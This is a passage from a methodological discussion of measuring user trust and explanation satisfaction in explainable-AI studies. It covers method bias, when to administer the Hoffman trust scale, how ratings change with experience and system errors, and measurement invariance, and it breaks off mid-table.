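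Using different response formats can reduce similarities between the scales, but it makes comparisons with earlier studies harder and may change what the items measure. Changing an established scale's format only to avoid shared method variance is therefore a poor choice. Different formats make more sense when a researcher already has another reason to prefer a questionnaire with different response options.

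**A marker variable** is a measure that should have nothing to do with satisfaction or trust but has a similar format. In the loan study, it might be a set of agreement items about gardening. If these items correlate with both scores, the researcher can use that correlation to estimate the effect of the shared method:

adjusted correlation = (observed correlation − marker correlation) / (1 − marker correlation).

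With an observed correlation of 0.50 and a marker correlation of 0.20, the adjusted correlation is 0.375, although the true correlation in the worked example was 0.50. The adjustment removes the effect of the shared method but not the dilution from random error, so it can make a correct correlation too low. A marker also adds questions and misses some causes of similar answers. For instance, people may believe that a system with good explanations must be trustworthy and answer accordingly, but their answers to questions about gardening wouldn't reflect that belief. Researchers need to choose the marker in advance so they can't pick whichever one gives the result they want.

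A two-factor test checks whether satisfaction and trust items form separate groups. If people do not distinguish satisfaction from trust, there is little point in studying the relationship between the two scores. But finding two factors does not rule out shared method variance.

Harman's single-factor test, a popular shortcut for checking for method bias, is particularly unreliable. Researchers put all the items into one factor analysis and conclude that method bias is not a problem if the first factor explains less than half the variation. Suppose two eight-item scales measure unrelated attitudes, and the shares of each item's variation due to attitude and method match the averages reported by Podsakoff and colleagues. If both scales share the whole method effect, the first factor explains about 47% of the variation, so the data pass the test. Yet the two scale scores correlate at about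 0.35, entirely because of the method. Podsakoff and colleagues recommend never using this test.

**A behavioural outcome** removes the need for a second rating. In the loan study, researchers could relate satisfaction to how often people followed correct advice and rejected incorrect advice. A habit of ticking "agree somewhat" would then affect the satisfaction ratings but not the recorded decisions. In Podsakoff and colleagues' review, correlations between positive measures were about 1.65 times as large when both measures came from the same source as when they came from different sources. Some of that difference may come from losing real information when using another source, as well as from removing bias.

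Reliance isn't the same as trust, so researchers who want to know how people feel about the system still need a trust questionnaire. If satisfaction predicts trust ratings but not decisions, the correlation between the ratings may be an artefact, or people may trust the system and still have good reasons to check its advice.

### Using the same scale more than once

Keeping a scale's format the same each time people answer it is more important than matching the formats of the satisfaction and trust scales. Hoffman and colleagues suggest giving the full trust scale partway through a series of cases and again at the end. If a loan officer's answering habits add 0.4 points to both scores, those points cancel out when the researcher subtracts one score from the other. But if the scale has five options the first time and seven the second, the researcher cannot tell how much of the difference comes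 from a change in trust.

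## Should a trust scale wait until people have used the system?

Hoffman and colleagues advised in 2018 giving the XAI trust scale only after people have had "considerable experience" with the system, and not just read an explanation. They did not say how many cases or hours count as considerable.

The preprint gives the instruction twice in identical words, once about Cahour and Forzy's cruise control questions and once about the XAI trust scale adapted from them. The instruction is odd for the cruise control questions, because Cahour and Forzy gave them to drivers using cruise control for the first time. The case for waiting therefore has to be based on the content of the items.

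### The argument for waiting

Hoffman and colleagues do not spell out their reasoning, but it probably runs like this:

1. The trust items ask whether the tool is predictable, reliable and quick, and whether the person likes using it.
2. People learn these things by seeing what the tool does over many cases.
3. Someone who has only read an explanation has seen no cases, so they must answer from something else, such as their general view of AI or how convincing the explanation sounded.
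4. Their score therefore doesn't measure the same thing as an experienced user's score.

Step 2 is the weakest because people can also learn about a tool from others. A loan officer whose bank reports that the system was right on 940 of its last 1,000 applications knows more about its reliability than a colleague who has tried it on 15.

People can also use a system without finding out when it is wrong. Participants in the rental price study, for example, never learned that the advice was random.

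Participants in trust studies often get no direct feedback on the system's accuracy. Vereschak, Bailly and Caramiaux (2021), in *How to Evaluate Trust in AI-Assisted Decision Making?*, surveyed 83 papers. Of the 65 quantitative studies, 39 gave participants immediate feedback and about six gave it later. In the remaining studies, roughly 20, participants may never have learned how the decisions turned out. The feedback was usually about the participant's own decision, so they had to infer how the system had done. A participant who rejects the advice and is then told they were wrong can infer that the advice was right. If participants learn only their percentage of correct decisions at the end, they can estimate the system's general accuracy but can't tell which advice was wrong.

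### What each trust item requires

The eight items need different amounts of experience.

| Trust item | Least experience needed for an informed answer |
|---|---|
| Wary of the tool | None, because not knowing the tool is a good reason to be wary |
| Feels safe relying on it for right answers | One explanation for the feeling, but feedback to know if the feeling is justified |
| Confident in it, and feels that it works well | One explanation for the confidence, but feedback to know if it works well |
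| Works very quickly | One case |
| Outputs are very predictable | Several cases, with or without feedback |
| Likes using it for decision making | Several cases, with or without feedback |
| Very reliable, and correct all the time | Several cases with feedback |
| Better than a novice | Several cases with feedback, and some idea of how novices do |

People who have only read an explanation can give an informed answer about whether they are wary of the system, and can report feeling safe or confident. Their answers to the other five items would mostly be guesses, so Hoffman and colleagues are right that the full scale should wait until people have used the system. For the items on whether the system is reliable and how it compares with a novice, people need feedback as well as use.

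People need to see fewer cases when an explanation gives the system's whole rule, such as refusing everyone who earns less than $30,000, because they can predict the system's outputs before seeing any. An explanation of a single refusal rarely allows this.

### How many cases are enough?

One mistake is enough for a user to disagree that the tool is correct all the time, but the user has to come across it. If mistakes occur at random and the user gets feedback on every case, then:

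chance of seeing no mistakes = accuracy ^ number of cases.

| System's accuracy | Chance of no mistakes in 5 cases | Chance of no mistakes in 15 cases | Cases needed for a 95% chance of at least one mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 33% | 4% | 14 |
| 90% | 59% | 21% | 29 |
| 95% | 77% | 46% | 59 |

How much experience people need before rating their trust depends on how accurate the system is. Almost everyone will see a mistake within 15 cases if the system is right 80% of the time. With a system that is right 95% of the time, nearly half of users would see no mistakes in 15 cases, and could sincerely agree that it is always correct.

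*Measures for explainable AI* mentions findings suggesting that people need fewer than ten cases to form a reasonable picture of an AI system and begin to trust it. Even if that is right, people can begin to trust a system well before they know how much trust it deserves.

The same article also links appropriate trust to hard cases and to seeing how, when and why the AI fails. A loan officer who saw only 15 easy applications would learn little about how the system handles self-employed applicants. Researchers can fit more failures into a short session by choosing the cases, but this makes the system look less accurate than it is. Three mistakes in 15 cases would make a system with 95% accuracy look like one with 80%.

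### Is it also too early to rate the explanation?

Hoffman and colleagues also place the satisfaction scale after use, but most of its items suit an early rating better than the trust items do. Right after reading an explanation, people can say whether it is satisfying, has sufficient detail, seems complete and shows how accurate the tool is. They need to try the tool before they can say whether the explanation told them how to use it. They can judge early whether it is useful to their goals if they already have goals, as a loan officer would, but someone recruited online may have none until they start the task.

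It is harder to decide when to ask people whether they know how the tool works. They can answer immediately, but an early rating records their feeling of understanding before anything has tested it. Hoffman and colleagues warn that people sometimes overestimate how well they understand complex systems, and that putting their understanding into words can correct this. Trying to predict the system's next decision would be another check.

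Ratings given before and after use measure somewhat different things. Suppose a loan officer reads "Refused because of low income" and rates the explanation as complete. An hour later, the system accepts someone with the same income, and the officer realises that the explanation left something out. The officer would now give the same explanation a lower rating. The first rating is close to a judgement of explanation goodness, while the second is closer to explanation satisfaction because it reflects how well the explanation worked for someone with a task.

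Late ratings also have problems, because people may forget the explanations or mark them down for the system's mistakes. In Warren and colleagues' experiment on drink-driving predictions, participants saw explanations for 40 cases, then made 40 more predictions without explanations before rating their satisfaction. A researcher who wants to know whether an explanation is clearly worded should ask much sooner.

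### Trust before use

The main objection to waiting is that people already trust or distrust a system before they use it, and this affects whether they use it at all. Lee and See's definition of trust requires uncertainty but not experience, and uncertainty is usually greatest before use. Hoff and Bashir (2015), who reviewed 127 studies in *Trust in automation*, say that trust often determines whether people are willing to rely on automation.

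Hoffman and colleagues accept much of this. They describe a sceptical user who moves towards justified trust after a good explanation, then is surprised by the system during later use. They also suggest that the most powerful way to evaluate an XAI system may be to see how easily prospective users adopt it, and cite early medical systems whose diagnoses doctors would not accept on faith. The doctors' attitudes were worth measuring even though they were not experienced users.

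Ratings taken only after use miss everyone who refuses to try the system. Suppose 60 of 100 loan officers use it and rate their trust at 4 on average, while the other 40 refuse and would have rated it at 2. The post-use average is 4, but the average for all 100 officers would be 3.2.

Most users of some systems never gain much experience with them. Woodcock, Mittelstadt and colleagues (2021), in *The Impact of Explanations on Layperson Trust in Artificial Intelligence–Driven Symptom Checker Apps*, point out that existing trust scales suit experts who use a system repeatedly, but people use a symptom checker only when they feel ill. They showed 750 healthy people a roughly three-minute video in which a chatbot diagnosed either migraine or temporal arteritis, a much rarer disease. The chatbot gave one of three kinds of explanation or none.

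Woodcock and colleagues wrote 12 items based on the satisfaction scale instead of using the XAI trust scale. The items covered faith in the system, willingness to act on its advice, satisfaction and comprehension. The type of explanation did not significantly affect the ratings for either disease. About half of participants (51%) said they would use such a checker when they would otherwise search Google for their symptoms, and 8.5% said they would never use one. A developer deciding whether to launch an app needs answers like these from people who have not yet used it.

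The objection is a good reason to measure trust before use, but not to measure it with the XAI trust scale. New users can say whether they expect a tool to be reliable, but they have no basis for saying whether it is.

Tambwekar and Gombolay (2023), in *Towards Reconciling Usability and Usefulness of Explainable AI Methodologies*, followed the 2018 instruction. They did not use the XAI trust scale because their participants were new to the AI and would spend only 20 minutes with it. The 231 participants watched a one-minute video of a simulated self-driving car and then tried to predict its actions using an explanation.

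Instead, the researchers adapted a questionnaire about online services. Many of its items suit new users because they are about the future, such as "This explainable agent would be easy to use". But its three trust items, including "This explainable agent is reliable", are in the present tense. People can't learn whether a car is reliable from a one-minute video, so changing the questionnaire did not solve the problem.

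In the same study, some participants saw the car crash and others saw it reach the finish line, although the same driving policy controlled it in both videos. The outcome they saw could affect how they perceived the explanation and how useful it was to them. Ratings after one outcome can partly reflect luck, and showing participants more cases before they rate would reduce this effect.

### Layers of trust

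Hoff and Bashir's model explains what people base their trust on at each moment, using three layers: dispositional, situational and learned trust. They divide learned trust into what people learned before using a system and what they learn while using it.

| Type of trust | What it depends on | A loan officer's example |
|---|---|---|
| Dispositional | A lasting tendency to trust automation | Has always been quick to trust computers |
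| Situational | The circumstances, such as workload, risk and self-confidence | Trusts the system more with small loans than with large ones |
| Initial learned | What the person knows before use, such as the system's reputation | Has heard that it works well at another branch |
| Dynamic learned | How the system performs during use | Has seen it make three mistakes in 15 cases |

A trust rating given before use reflects personality, circumstances and the system's reputation. A rating given after use also reflects the system's performance, but the first three still affect it. Two officers who have seen the same 15 cases may still give different ratings because one is generally more trusting.

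An explanation can affect more than one type of trust. If people read it before use, it contributes to initial learned trust. Kraus and colleagues (2019) found in *The More You Know* that even during a first drive with an automated car, trust depends partly on what people learned beforehand. During use, an explanation can change how people interpret a mistake. Researchers should therefore ask before the first case if they want to know what an explanation does on its own. To find out whether it leads to better-founded trust, they need to ask after use, when people have been able to compare the explanation with what the system does.

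Researchers can measure dispositional trust separately, with questions about automation in general. The 2018 preprint reviews one such questionnaire, published by Singh and colleagues in 1993. It asks about devices such as cash machines and medical scanners. Hoffman and colleagues rejected it for XAI partly because it presupposes experience and so would not suit people who are learning to use a system. This objection is strange, given what they say about their own scale. Singh's questions presuppose experience with everyday devices, which most people have used before a study starts. The questions would need updating, though, since one is about programming a video recorder.

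### Two pieces of advice in the same preprint

The instruction to wait is in the appendices of the 2018 preprint. In the main text, Hoffman and colleagues recommend measuring trust repeatedly and criticise existing scales for treating it as a fixed state to be measured once, at the end. They suggest giving "the scale or selected scale items" after individual trials, including after individual explanations. Read literally, this allows researchers to give the full scale earlier than the instruction in the appendices does.

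Giving the explanations during use resolves part of the conflict. A loan officer who reads a sixth explanation has already seen five cases. Five cases may not count as considerable experience, but only a rating after the first explanation would clearly break the instruction.

Another solution is to repeat a few items and save the full scale for later. This fits *Measures for explainable AI* better than it fits the preprint. The article mentions only "selected scale items" for use after trials or blocks of trials, and suggests giving the full scale partway through a series and again at the end.

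Neither version specifies which items to select. Researchers can use the items on being wary and feeling safe from the first explanation, and add predictability after a few cases. Reliability should wait until people have had feedback. Asking about it earlier would bring back the problem that the instruction is meant to avoid, even if reliability seems most central to trust. Any comparison over time has to use the same items, because early answers to two items are not comparable with a later average of all eight.

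The 2023 article omits the instruction to wait, without explanation. The article is shorter and condenses the preprint's appendices into tables and a few paragraphs, so Hoffman and colleagues may have cut the instruction to save space. The omission doesn't show that they changed their minds, but researchers who read only the article won't know that the scale was meant for experienced users.

The article also doesn't settle the general question of timing. It asks how often people should complete a scale and whether measurement should be longitudinal, and it warns against overburdening participants. Its only direct question about whether to ask before or after use concerns a curiosity scale. The preprint recommends repeated trust ratings, but the article uses the more tentative "might be."

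### When researchers ask in practice

Most researchers wait until people have had some contact with the system. Vereschak and colleagues grouped 55 studies by when they gave their questionnaires. The counts add up to 62, so some studies appear to fall into more than one group.

| When participants answered | Studies |
|---|---|
| After the interaction | 22 |
| After each condition | 13 |
| After each trial | 13 |
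| After each block of trials | 6 |
| Before and after the interaction | 5 |
| Before the interaction only | 3 |

"After the interaction" can mean very different amounts of experience, even among studies that used the Hoffman scales or items based on them.

| Study | Experience before the ratings | Items |
|---|---|---|
| Scharowski and colleagues | One short video of each system | XAI trust scale |
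| Woodcock and colleagues | One video of about three minutes | 12 items based on the satisfaction scale |
| Gao and colleagues | Three code changes with each version of the AI reviewer | Seven items from the XAI trust scale |
| Warren and colleagues | 80 predictions, 40 of them with feedback | Both Hoffman scales |

Three code changes give people little basis for judging an AI reviewer, because a reviewer that is correct only 80% of the time would still get all three right about half the time.

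The experiment by Warren and colleagues comes closest to "considerable experience", but only for some items. Participants predicted what the app would decide, and the feedback showed them the app's decision as the correct answer. After forty rounds, they had a good basis for rating how predictable the app was. But they had learned nothing about how often it was wrong, so they had no better basis for rating its reliability than when they started.

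Researchers should report how many cases people saw, what feedback they got and how many mistakes they could have noticed. *Preliminary Quantitative Study on Explainability and Trust in AI Systems*, for example, describes 15 participants who made loan decisions with two systems, one about 90% accurate and the other about 65%, but gives the number of scenarios as 5 in one place and 15 in another. The more accurate system would make no mistakes for 59% of participants with 5 scenarios and 21% with 15, so readers can't tell how much the trust ratings reflect experience of the system's mistakes.

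Pre-use questionnaires also need a clear description, because some of them are not about the system in the study. *Engaging with AI* (2025) reports trust ratings from before and after an experiment on AI explanations. In the first questionnaire, people reported which AI tools they used, how often they used them and how far they trusted AI systems. Those answers are a reasonable baseline for trust in AI generally, but they don't measure what people expected of the particular system they were about to use.

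## How do ratings change between an explanation and later use?

Most of the XAI trust items are based on a cruise control study by Cahour and Forzy. They asked nine first-time users to rate their trust before the study began, after a presentation of the system, and after driving with it on an open road. Trust fell after the presentation and rose again after the drive.

### Why a good explanation can lower trust

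The drivers saw one of three presentations: a written description of the cruise control's functions, written instructions for using it that covered difficult situations, or a film of it in use. Cahour and Forzy attribute the fall in trust to idealistic expectations. The drivers had imagined cruise control would be simple, and the presentations, especially the film, showed them it was not. Their ratings of its efficiency also fell.

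The lower ratings did not stop anyone from using the system. The drivers who had seen the film also ended up knowing more of its functions and understanding it better. A researcher who asked about trust only after the presentation might have rejected the film, although it probably taught people the most. The fall in trust would have been missed if the drivers had been asked only before the study and after the drive.

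Nine drivers are too few to settle much. If trust were equally likely to rise or fall, a fall in at least eight of the nine would be unlikely (p = .04), but a fall in at least seven would not be (p = .18). Comparisons between the presentations are even weaker, because each presentation had only three drivers. Even if everyone who saw the film gave lower ratings than everyone who read a given description, a rank test would give p = .10. No group drove without a presentation, so the study cannot show how much of the later rise depended on what the drivers had learned beforehand.

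In a follow-up, *Familiarization with a Forward Collision Warning on driving simulator*, Koustanai, Mas and colleagues (2010) studied a system that is harder to trust. The device warns drivers when they are too close to the car in front, but it sometimes gives unnecessary alarms and ignores stopped vehicles. Twelve drivers only read about these limits, while seven others read the same text and then practised with the device in a simulator. Both groups rated the device at that point and again after a longer test drive.

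The drivers who had practised were less likely to think that the alarms were too frequent. They also tended to find the device more useful and less frustrating, although these differences were not quite significant. Koustanai and colleagues infer from the other ratings that practice probably increased trust, but they report no result for the trust questionnaire. Practice also made drivers less confident in their own driving, and they kept a longer distance from the car in front. People may therefore rely on a system more because they trust themselves less, which a questionnaire about the system alone would not reveal.

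### When the system works

Trust usually rises when people use a system that works. *Acceptance and Trust* (2023) reports ratings from 31 drivers before and after their first drive in a commercially available automated car, in real traffic.

| | Before the drive | After the drive |
|---|---|---|
| Trust | 4.84 | 6.12 |
| Mistrust | 2.55 | 2.03 |

The increase in trust is large. The fall in mistrust is smaller than the paper reports, because the published means and standard deviations give an effect size of about 0.6, not 0.887. The drivers' trust ratings also became more alike, and their standard deviation fell from 1.08 to 0.60. Before the drive, the drivers had to rely on what they had heard or imagined about automated cars. Afterwards, they had all experienced one that worked. High ratings may also have left less room for them to differ.

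A rise like this can have at least two causes. The drivers learned that the car could handle ordinary traffic, and people also tend to feel more at ease with something they have tried, even if they have learned little about when it fails. Some questionnaires measure this familiarity directly. The Jian scale includes the item "I am familiar with the system", and ratings on that item ought to rise with use however well the system performs. Researchers who see a small rise in the average score should check whether the rise remains when they leave that item out.

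People also start with different expectations, so the same performance can raise one person's trust and lower another's. A loan officer who expects the system to be right half the time will probably trust it more after seeing it get 12 of 15 applications right, while a colleague who expects it to be right every time will probably trust it less. If the two groups are the same size, the average rating may not change, even though everyone has learned something. It therefore helps to report how many people's ratings rose and how many fell, as well as the average change.

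### When the system makes mistakes

In two driving-simulator experiments, drivers repeatedly rated their trust in an automated car during a single drive, while it drove itself on a motorway. Trust rose gradually, fell when the car malfunctioned or asked the driver to take over, and recovered once the car was driving without errors again. In the second experiment, trust did not fall after the malfunction among drivers who had learned beforehand why malfunctions might happen and what the car would do.

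Together with the cruise control study, this suggests that information about a system's limits can lower trust at first but help maintain it later. Someone who expects occasional failures has less reason to change their mind when one happens. A single rating before use would make the warning look harmful, while one taken straight after a failure would make it look helpful.

People can also keep trusting an AI after it makes several mistakes in a row. In *Impact of EXplainable AI on Trust Evolution with AI Error Severity* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), 280 people screened X-ray images of baggage with an AI's help. Most participants could see explanations, which either highlighted the part of the image that influenced the AI's answer or showed similar objects from its training data. The AI was right about the first 12 bags, obviously wrong about the next three, and right about the last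 24.

Participants completed the Jian scale before the first bag and after the last. Among the 232 who had viewed explanations both before and after the errors, ratings became more favourable on every item except the one on whether the AI behaved in an underhanded way, which did not change significantly.

Trust rose despite three consecutive errors, which makes sense given what participants knew. Wang and colleagues had told them in advance that the AI was 84.7% accurate, and it was then right about 36 of 39 bags, or 92%. Anyone who kept track would have found the AI more accurate than they had been told. Participants also gave their final ratings after a long run of correct answers, and those ratings might have been much lower straight after the third error.

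The two questionnaires could not detect a temporary fall in trust between them, but participants' decisions give some idea of what happened. Participants agreed with the AI much less often during its three errors, then about as often as before on the next bags. The drop does not show that trust fell, since disagreeing with an obviously wrong answer is good judgement, but the recovery suggests that the errors did little lasting damage to people's willingness to follow the AI.

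The rise in trust also can't be attributed to the explanations, because the before-and-after analysis left out the people who saw none, and their trust might have risen too. The two explanation groups felt equally familiar with the AI beforehand but not afterwards, which is better evidence that explanations had an effect.

*Trust Development and Explainability* (Zafari, de Pagter and colleagues, 2024) followed 171 people for seven days as they studied texts for quizzes with an assistant that recommended which parts to read. Participants believed an AI made the recommendations, but the researchers wrote them. People who received a faulty recommendation trusted the assistant significantly less afterwards than those whose assistant was always accurate.

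Some participants could read explanations of how the assistant worked. Trust seemed to recover faster in this group, but the difference was not significant. There were signs that explanations made the assistant seem more trustworthy even to people who never opened them. If this effect is real, it must come from the reassurance of having explanations available, since these people had not read them. Researchers who offer optional explanations should therefore record who reads them.

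### Does it matter which cases come first?

*The Role of Domain Expertise in User Trust* (Nourani, King and Ragan, 2020) tested whether early mistakes damage trust more than late ones. The 111 participants saw 40 images of insects and similar animals, each with an AI's label and a highlighted area to explain it. About half had studied entomology for at least a year, and the rest knew little about it. The AI labelled 19 of the images correctly. Some participants saw all the correct labels first, while others saw all the wrong ones first.

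After every five images, participants rated their trust from 1 to 7. At the end, they estimated the AI's accuracy and completed the trust questionnaire from the 2018 preprint.

Experts who saw the AI's mistakes first trusted it significantly less, averaged over all eight ratings, than experts who saw its correct labels first. Their trust started low and rose only slightly when the AI began getting everything right. One of them wrote that the accuracy "got much better towards the end, but by then I distrusted" the system. Among the experts who saw the correct labels first, trust started high and fell as the mistakes appeared.

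However, this average does not show that first impressions biased anyone, because the two groups had seen different evidence at almost every rating.

| Images seen so far | Share correct, correct labels first | Share correct, wrong labels first |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100% | 0% |
| 20 | 95% | 0% |
| 30 | 63% | 30% |
| 40 | 47.5% | 47.5% |

Suppose an expert always based their trust on the AI's accuracy so far. Averaged over the eight ratings, that accuracy would be about 80% if the correct labels came first and 17% if the wrong ones did. Even an unbiased expert would therefore give very different average ratings in the two orders.

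The ratings at the end are a better test because everyone had seen the same 40 images by then. The experts' estimates of the AI's accuracy still depended significantly on the order, which is good evidence that first impressions lasted. But trust questionnaire scores did not differ significantly between the two orders (p = .055), and there was no clear sign that the order affected experts more than novices. The questionnaire may have been less sensitive to first impressions, or the study may have been too small to detect a modest effect.

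First impressions may matter less when mistakes are rarer. Wang and colleagues describe a 2024 study by Kahr and colleagues in which early errors reduced trust, but trust recovered quickly. In the insect study, the experts who saw the mistakes first saw 21 of them before the AI got anything right. Few real systems would fail so consistently and then become perfect, so the study shows the effect of an extreme order but doesn't establish how much order matters in ordinary use.

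The novices' ratings barely depended on the order. They trusted the AI more than the experts did and overestimated its accuracy, although it was wrong more than half the time. Nobody told participants which labels were wrong, and most novices could not tell a brown argus butterfly from a metalmark, so the forty cases gave them very little of the evidence about the AI's accuracy that the experts had. Users can therefore rate a system highly after use because it is good or because they cannot see its mistakes.

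### When people have to apply what they understood

People can feel they understand a system less after using it than they did right after the explanation, even if the system makes no mistakes. People often believe they understand how something works until they have to explain or use it. Psychologists call this the illusion of explanatory depth.

Chromik and colleagues (2021) studied this illusion in people without a technical background in AI. Participants rated their own understanding lower after they had to apply what they thought they had learned from a system's explanations. This matters for most XAI studies because many systems are intended for such people. The thesis *Human-centric Explanation Facilities* defines them as people who have no training in machine learning but use a system's predictions in their own tasks, a description that fits most loan officers.

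Explanations of single decisions can easily create an illusion of understanding. Suppose a loan officer reads that the system refused one applicant because of low income and another because of high debt. Both reasons are clear, so the officer feels they know how the system works. But when they have to predict its decision for someone with a low income and no debt, they realise they do not know how it weighs the two.

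An early satisfaction rating can favour explanations that are easy to read over ones that are useful. For example, two explanations might both score 4.2 out of 5 straight after reading, but after users have tried to predict five of the system's decisions, one might score 4.0 and the other 3.1. The second explanation made users feel they understood the system until they tried to predict its decisions, and only the later rating shows this.

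Ratings can fall even when people's early sense of understanding was justified. A very hard test could make people doubt an understanding that is good enough for their work, and feedback on their mistakes could put them in a bad mood. Researchers should give every group the same test and compare how far the ratings fall. They should also check whether the explanation with the smaller fall led to better predictions, because it could seem better just by making people more confident.

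Researchers have collected repeated ratings of trust much more often than of satisfaction, so it is unclear how satisfaction usually changes over weeks of use. It could fall as people discover what an explanation left out, or rise as they learn to read it.

### Separating the effect of the explanation from the effect of use

Most of these studies cannot show whether a change came from the explanation, from using the system, or from both. The clearest design randomly assigns people to see an explanation or not, and asks for ratings both before the first case and after the last. Here is an invented set of results for the loan system:

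| Average trust | No explanation | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Before the first case | 3.2 | 3.6 |
| After 15 cases | 3.5 | 3.5 |

The explanation raised trust by 0.4 before use, but the difference had disappeared by the end. Use raised trust by 0.3 among people who had seen no explanation and lowered it by 0.1 among those who had. The explanation had raised expectations a little above what the system could deliver. A researcher would miss this with only the ratings after use (the bottom row), and conclude that the explanation had no effect, or with only the ratings from people who saw the explanation (the right-hand column), and conclude that using the system slightly lowers trust.

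In *User Trust in Intelligent Systems*, Holliday, Wilson and Stumpf (2016) asked 15 people to label parts of an interview transcript with help from a system that learned from their corrections. Participants rated their trust before the system had labelled anything, at regular intervals during the task, and at the end. Trust rose and then returned to its original level among those who saw explanations, but fell over time among those who saw none.

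The final ratings did not differ significantly, so with only a questionnaire at the end, explanations would have appeared to make no difference. Participants also thought aloud as they worked, and their comments help explain the pattern. People with explanations mostly talked about how well the system performed, and their trust fell when its labels got worse. People without explanations were frustrated that they could not see how it made its decisions.

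Holliday and colleagues make a good case for repeated ratings, but they give only weak evidence that the explanations caused the difference between the groups. Each group had only seven or eight people. If the groups ended at a similar level, the group without explanations must have started higher, which could easily happen by chance in such small groups.

Sometimes a researcher wants to know only how reading an explanation changes ratings, before the person uses the system. Asking the same person before and after reading may reveal what the study is about and lead them to look for reasons to change their answers. *Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making in Multi-Agent Systems* (2023) avoids this by asking each participant the trust questions only once. Participants rated explanations of a self-driving car's actions, and each had an equal chance of answering the trust questions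 before or after seeing the explanations. The difference between the two groups estimates the effect of reading and rating the explanations.

The trust items in that study closely resembled those in the XAI trust scale, but they asked about self-driving cars in general ("Self-driving cars are reliable"). A few explanations of one car may not change people's opinion of all such cars, even if they change their opinion of that one. Researchers who use this design should usually ask about the system they explained.

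In other studies, it is less clear what people experienced between the two ratings. In *Vision-Integrated LLMs for Autonomous Driving Assistance* (2025), 45 experienced drivers completed a trust questionnaire before judging three dangerous driving scenarios themselves. They then read a language-model driving assistant's answers for the same scenarios and completed the questionnaire again. They never had to decide whether to follow the assistant's advice. Their second ratings probably reflect how closely its answers matched their own.

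That questionnaire also covers people's general tendency to trust automation and their view of the developers' intentions. A driver can learn something about the assistant's competence from three answers, but almost nothing about either of these. A similar rise in ratings on all the components would suggest that participants had formed a better general impression rather than learned something specific.

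An explanation can also contain its own errors, which are easy to confuse with the system's errors. In *What Did My Car Say?*, a simulated driving study of 232 people, Kaufman and Kirsh (2024) made errors in a self-driving car's explanations a separate factor and measured both satisfaction with the explanations and confidence in the car's ability. With both measures, researchers can test whether bad explanations from a car that drives well lower only satisfaction or also trust.

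Ratings before use can also help show whether trust affects performance or the other way round. Carragher, Sturman and Hancock (2024), in *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams*, first analysed answers from 101 people who had judged whether pairs of photographs showed the same person, alone and then with help from a simulated face recognition system. People who said afterwards that they would prefer a computer's help next time had improved by 12.9 percentage points with the system, compared with 5.6 for those who would prefer a person's help.

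Trusting the system may have helped people use it well, or doing well with it may have led them to like it. Carragher and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment, in which 160 people answered questions about trust before and after using a system that was 95% accurate. Again, people who trusted the system more relative to their confidence in their own ability improved more. A link with the earlier ratings is more convincing than a link with the later ones, because people gave the earlier ratings before their performance with the system could influence them.

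### How much use is enough?

*Measures for explainable AI* repeats a claim from Schraagen and colleagues (2020) that people need fewer than ten cases to begin to trust a system. This is plausible, because ratings in the studies above changed after a single drive or a handful of cases, although ratings can begin to change long before they stabilize.

In the insect study, the same system looked perfect to one group after ten images and useless to the other. Chance can produce a milder version of this effect. If the loan system is right 80% of the time, about 11% of users will see no mistakes in their first ten applications, and about 12% will see four or more. These two groups are likely to give quite different ratings, even if the users and the explanations were otherwise alike. With 40 cases instead of ten, the typical gap between the accuracy a user sees and the system's true accuracy falls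 from about 13 percentage points to 6.

The best evidence on how long ratings take to stabilize comes from a study by Beggiato and colleagues, which Walker and colleagues describe. Fifteen drivers read the manual for adaptive cruise control, which keeps a safe distance from the car in front, and then drove the same route with it ten times over two months. Their trust scores on the Jian scale rose steeply after the first drive and were stable after the fifth.

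Five drives give the system many more than ten occasions to speed up or slow down. The drives were also spread over weeks, so drivers had time to think about the system between sessions. Five sessions may not be enough for an AI whose results take longer to check. A driver can tell within seconds whether cruise control is working, but a loan officer may wait years to find out whether an applicant repays.

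Stable trust ratings can also be wrong because users have forgotten some of the system's limitations. Drivers in Beggiato and colleagues' study gradually forgot limitations that they had read about in the manual but had not encountered on the road, and their trust settled without taking those limitations into account. An explanation of a system's weaknesses may therefore need repeating, especially if users rarely encounter them.

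For this reason, Walker and colleagues argue that researchers should measure experience by the number of different situations people have met rather than by time or distance. A driver who has spent 50 hours on straight motorways is still inexperienced with sharp bends.

Researchers can check whether ratings have settled by repeating a few trust items after each block of cases and finding when the average and most individual ratings stop changing. They can check whether participants have had a fair chance to judge the system by listing the main kinds of case, including the ones it handles badly, and reporting how many of these kinds each participant saw. If ratings are stable after 20 easy cases but drop as soon as a hard one appears, those 20 cases were not enough for participants to judge the system fairly.

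## How should ratings taken at different times be compared?

One participant in the transcript study by Holliday and colleagues gave a low trust rating at the start, a higher one in the middle, and the same low rating again later. She gave the first rating before the system had labelled anything, saying, "Instinctively, I wouldn't trust it." By the last rating, she had seen many of its labels and blamed "how it's answered". The same low rating reflected caution about an unknown system at first and a judgement of its work later.

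Two ratings can be comparable even if people had different reasons for giving them. Kohn and colleagues note that a person's general tendency to trust matters less as they gain experience, so the same attitude can have different sources at different times. The comparison fails when the relationship between the items and the attitude changes, for instance because people now mean something different by "reliable".

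### How a rating can fall while trust stays the same

A simple model describes a person's answer to one item:

rating = intercept + loading × attitude + error.

The attitude is the person's trust, measured so that average trust before use is zero. The intercept is the rating that someone with that average level of trust tends to give. The loading is how much the rating rises when trust rises by one unit. The error is everything else that affects the answer, such as misreading the question.

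Suppose some loan officers rate a system's reliability before and after using it. At first, they call a system reliable if it gets most decisions right. After seeing a few failures, they call a system reliable only if it is almost never wrong. They had expected about that many failures, so they trust the system as much as before.

| | Before use | After use |
|---|---|---|
| Average trust | 0 | 0 |
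| Loading | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Intercept | 3.8 | 3.4 |
| Average rating | 3.8 | 3.4 |

The average rating falls by 0.4 because the intercept fell, but a researcher who used only this item would conclude that the failures had damaged trust. A change in the meaning of one word affects short scales more than long ones. If the other items were unaffected, the same shift would lower the average by 0.13 in a three-item scale and by only 0.05 in an eight-item scale.

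Loadings can change too. Before use, people are mostly guessing when they rate predictability, so their ratings may have little to do with trust. Suppose the loading is 0.3 before use and 0.9 afterwards, and an explanation raises trust by half a unit at both times. The explanation would raise the predictability rating by 0.15 before use and 0.45 afterwards, so it would seem three times as effective after use.

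### Testing measurement invariance

A scale has measurement invariance if it relates to the underlying attitude in the same way at both times. Researchers test this by fitting a model to both sets of answers together and adding one requirement at a time.

| Step | What must be the same at both times | An example of failure | What researchers can compare if it holds |
|---|---|---|---|
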